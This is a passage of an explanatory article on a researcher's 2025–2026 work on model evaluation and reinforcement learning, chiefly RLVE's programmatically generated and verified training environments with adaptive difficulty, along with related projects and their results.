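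### Where the method depends on language models

GPT-4o mini labelled the items, described the nodes and, in the tests of accuracy, identified which items belonged to each weakness. It also judged the WildChat10K answers and wrote the training problems and their solutions. MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, supplies only final answers, so GPT-4o mini also wrote its reference solutions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that these may contain errors. If GPT-4o mini is wrong about what a type of problem requires, that mistake could affect both the profile and the test of it.

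In one check, the researchers relied less on GPT-4o mini, placing new items in the tree by comparing embeddings instead of asking it whether each item matched a node's description. Models generally scored below the threshold on items placed in weak nodes, and lower still when the researchers lowered the threshold. They also used a tree built from MATH to sort problems from CollegeMath, a different benchmark, to see whether the weaknesses carried over. These checks support the grouping of items more than the descriptions, since a model can be weak on a group whose description is misleading.

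EvalTree also can't find a weakness that its benchmark doesn't test. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, addressed this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They found 314 concepts that a set of ten benchmarks never activated, including some about law and about how an assistant discusses its own instructions.

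All of these follow-up studies are by other researchers. No 2026 paper on evaluation is confirmed as Zeng's.

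## How does RLVE train models on problems that a program can check?

RLVE (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifiable Environments) trains models on problems generated by programs, which also check the answers and make the problems harder as the model improves. The EvalTree experiments instead used practice problems from a language model, which could get the solutions wrong.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 environments for it. The paper has 17 authors, and Zeng is listed first of the four who contributed equally, with Hamish Ivison, Yiping Wang and Lifan Yuan. It came out in November 2025 and appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It is the only 2026 publication on training confirmed as Zeng's.

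### Why a fixed set of problems stops helping

The researchers trained their models with DAPO, an RL algorithm in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and the algorithm compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

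| Problem | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Suitable | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Too hard | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When every attempt gets the same reward, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. DAPO throws such problems out and draws new ones, but only after the model has made its attempts, and generating those is usually the slowest part of training. RLVE uses 16 attempts per problem, so if a model is right 99% of the time on some type of problem, all 16 attempts will be right on about 85% of those problems.

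Even so, a fixed set of problems can stay useful for longer than this suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on a single problem. Zeng was the third author. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when they trained it on 1,209 problems. Within 100 training steps the model solved its one problem almost every time, yet its average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. But Wang and colleagues attributed much of the improvement from some single problems, and from the larger set, to the model learning the expected answer format.

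### From a random network to a reward

An environment in RLVE consists of a template for the question, a generator that makes up the details, and a verifier that calculates the reward. The generator takes a difficulty level *d*, a whole number from 0 upwards.

In one of the 400 environments, the model has to find a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network of one-way links that visits every point exactly once. Here is an invented problem at level 2:

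1. The generator sets the number of points, *N*, to *d* + 3. At level 2 there are five, numbered 0 to 4.
2. It puts the points in a random order, such as 3 0 4 1 2, and links each one to the next. This guarantees that the problem has a solution.
3. It adds some random links, such as 0 to 1 and 2 to 4.
4. The template presents the links as a question, and the model answers with a list of points.
5. The verifier counts the steps in the answer that follow a real link. If *x* steps do, the reward is (*x*/(*N* − 1))⁵.

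These are the rewards for five possible answers:

| Answer | What is right or wrong | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 0 4 1 2 | All four steps follow a link | 1 |
| 3 0 1 2 4 | All four steps follow a link | 1 |
| 0 4 1 2 3 | Three of the four steps follow a link | 0.24 |
| 3 0 4 0 2 | Visits point 0 twice | −0.5 |
| Text with no list of numbers | Unreadable | −1 |

The second answer is not the route the generator planned, but it gets full marks because the verifier only checks whether an answer follows the rules. A computer can check a Hamiltonian path quickly, but finding one in a large network can take too long to be practical. Since the generator builds the network around a path, no program has to search for one. Partial credit also lets wrong attempts get different rewards, so a problem may give a useful training signal even if the model never solves it.

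The integration environment works similarly. Its generator makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier checks the model's answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the derivative the model was given.

In other environments the verifier does solve the problem, which is easy because it can run code and the model can't. A program can sort a list far more reliably than a language model, but Zeng and colleagues wanted the model to practise the reasoning, as a child learns to multiply by hand despite having a calculator. They adapted many environments from programming competition problems, including one from China's 2018 National Olympiad in Informatics. Zeng won a gold medal at the 2019 olympiad, according to the biography for Zeng's February 2026 talk on *RLVE*. Zeng was a second-year PhD student at the time of the talk,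 according to the same biography, so the PhD probably began in autumn 2024.

### How the difficulty rises

Each environment has its own range of difficulty, from a lowest level ℓ to a highest level *h*. Both start at 0, and the rule for changing them is:

1. For each new problem, choose an environment at random, then a level at random between ℓ and *h*.
2. Count the attempts at level *h* and how many of them are correct.
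3. Once there are at least 128 attempts at that level (16 attempts at each of eight problems), calculate the accuracy. If it is 90% or more, raise *h* by one.
4. Set the counts back to zero, whether or not *h* went up.
5. If the range now covers more than four levels, raise ℓ to *h* − 3.

If the model makes exactly 128 attempts, it must get 116 right to move up. When *h* reaches 5 in the Hamiltonian path environment, the model gets networks of five to eight points. There is no maximum level, and the rule never makes an environment easier.

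### Does adaptive difficulty help?

Zeng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a single environment, either sorting or multiplication. They compared adaptive difficulty with three fixed ranges: levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100.

With levels 0–1, the model mastered all the problems, and the share that gave a useful signal fell to zero. The wider fixed ranges still provided some useful problems, but a much smaller share than adaptive difficulty did. On new problems from the same environment at levels 0–19, adaptive training matched or beat training on levels 0–20, even though that range was almost identical to the test's.

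The 0–100 range was a weak baseline, at least for sorting. A list at level *d* has roughly 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers, which is about 20 at level 20 but about 41,000 at level 100. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens, so many of the problems in that range were impossible.

The researchers then trained four models on 256 environments together. After 400 steps, the highest level reached in each environment ranged from 0 to 12. Training on a fixed range of 0–20 gave consistently worse results, but more than a third of its problems were at levels that no environment had reached under adaptive training. A fixed range of 0–12 would have been a harder test of adaptive training. It would still have been wrong for many environments, and setting 256 ranges by hand is impractical.

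### Does adding environments help?

To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with adaptive difficulty. The single environment was multiplication, and the set of four added division, sorting and a number game. The researchers then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments left out of training.

All four models did better on these unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. One environment can generate any number of problems, so the improvement came from more kinds of problems rather than more problems.

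Some of the unseen environments closely resemble ones used in training. For example, the test included the Skyscraper puzzle and sorting with two stacks, while the 256 training environments included a Skyscraper variant and sorting with one stack. Part of the gain from increasing the number of training environments from 16 to 256 may therefore come from practice on similar tasks.

### Results on other benchmarks

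Zeng and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, using six benchmarks that other researchers had made. Four cover mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench), one covers programming (LiveCodeBench) and one covers logical reasoning (BBEH). They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on all 400 environments.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Alternative to RLVE | Average over six benchmarks |
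|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Over 20,000 GPU hours of RL | More RL on the same 136,000 problems | RLVE gained 3.37 points, the alternative 0.49 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Worked examples, but no RL for reasoning | RL on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 maths problems | RLVE finished about 2 points ahead |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 had stopped improving much on its original problems. RLVE took about 1,100 GPU hours to produce its gain, while the alternative took 3,600. However, the researchers got the alternative's finished model from the ProRL team instead of training it themselves, so the two runs may have differed in more than the problems they used.

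The second comparison is fairer because both runs used the same settings and number of steps. RLVE did better on programming and logic, as one might expect, since the other run trained on maths problems. But it also did better on two maths benchmarks, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and about the same on AIME. This is good evidence that practice on artificial puzzles can carry over to ordinary maths problems.

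Zeng and colleagues also argued that RLVE is much cheaper than building a dataset like DeepMath-103K, which cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 GPU hours. That comparison leaves out the labour of writing 400 environments by hand, which they described as substantial.

The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether RLVE would help the much larger models that leading companies train. Many of the puzzles may already be easy for those models. Puzzle difficulty has no maximum level, which should help, but only where a harder version of a puzzle still requires reasoning that is useful for other tasks. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with RLVE are on Hugging Face for other researchers to test.

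### Tasks that no program can check

RLVE's most serious limit is that it needs an algorithm to calculate the reward. No algorithm can reliably determine whether a story is good or a research report is sound. Zeng and colleagues left such tasks for future work. They noted that the difficulty of these tasks is also hard to control, since nothing in them is equivalent to adding a point to a network. Developers can use reward models for these tasks, but LLMBar showed that a polished wrong answer could easily mislead the reward models of 2023.

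RLVE's verifiers look only at the final answer, so they can reward lucky guesses. In the environment based on the 2018 olympiad problem, the answer is a count. To calculate the reward, the verifier divides the smaller of the model's count and the true count by the larger, and raises the result to the tenth power. A model that answers 95 when the true count is 100 gets a reward of about 0.6, whether it reasoned almost correctly or guessed.

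Writing environments is also hard to automate. The researchers asked leading language models to write them, but found it difficult to maintain quality without human help. Each environment needed an unambiguous question, a generator that efficiently produced valid and varied problems, and a verifier that could handle unexpected answers. The models often failed to design problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a Hamiltonian path.

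The original environments also involve only one question and one answer. *Ecom-RLVE*, an early Hugging Face project by other developers, extends the method to conversations with online shoppers. It has eight environments for tasks such as filling a cart and handling returns, and its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them for 300 steps. They reported that adaptive difficulty and more environments also helped in this setting, but described the results as early.

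### Zeng's part in other projects

Yiping Wang, one of RLVE's four equal contributors, also led *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which applies a similar idea to unsolved problems. Zeng was again the third author. In *ThetaEvolve*, a model repeatedly edits programs that search for better solutions to a mathematical problem. A fixed evaluator scores each new program, and the system stores it for later editing. The model therefore works from increasingly good programs, and RL can train it on the scores during this process.

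One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.63598308, compared with 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that used much stronger models, and 2.63598283 for the previous best. The 8-billion-parameter model also beat AlphaEvolve without any training, but across two models and four problems, runs with RL consistently did better than runs without it.

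Zeng had a smaller part in Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the finished models along with their training data, code and intermediate versions (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, whose training data is not public.

Olmo 3's contribution statement lists Zeng, who is not a core contributor, with 26 others under data curation and experimentation for the middle and later stages of training, without specifying who worked on what. Some of that work involved the same problem as RLVE. For one set of RL experiments, the team removed maths problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

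*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) concerns writing that a program can't easily check. He, Yen and colleagues gave models a list of short factual statements and had them write a text that added no others. In the stricter version, the text also had to include every statement. No model they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met the stricter requirement in more than 30% of its texts. Zeng was fifth of the ten authors on the paper, which was presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

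They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do better, using pairs of texts constructed so that the right choice was known. They took a list of statements and a text that covered it, removed some of the statements, and had a model write a second text from the shorter list. The first text is the right choice for the full list, but the second is right for the shorter list because the first still contains the removed statements.

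Training on these pairs, after a round of ordinary fine-tuning, raised the model's average F1 score in the stricter version from 69.1% to 91.0%. Unlike in RLVE, language models help calculate the score by splitting each text into statements and deciding whether they match the list, so any mistakes they make affect the result.
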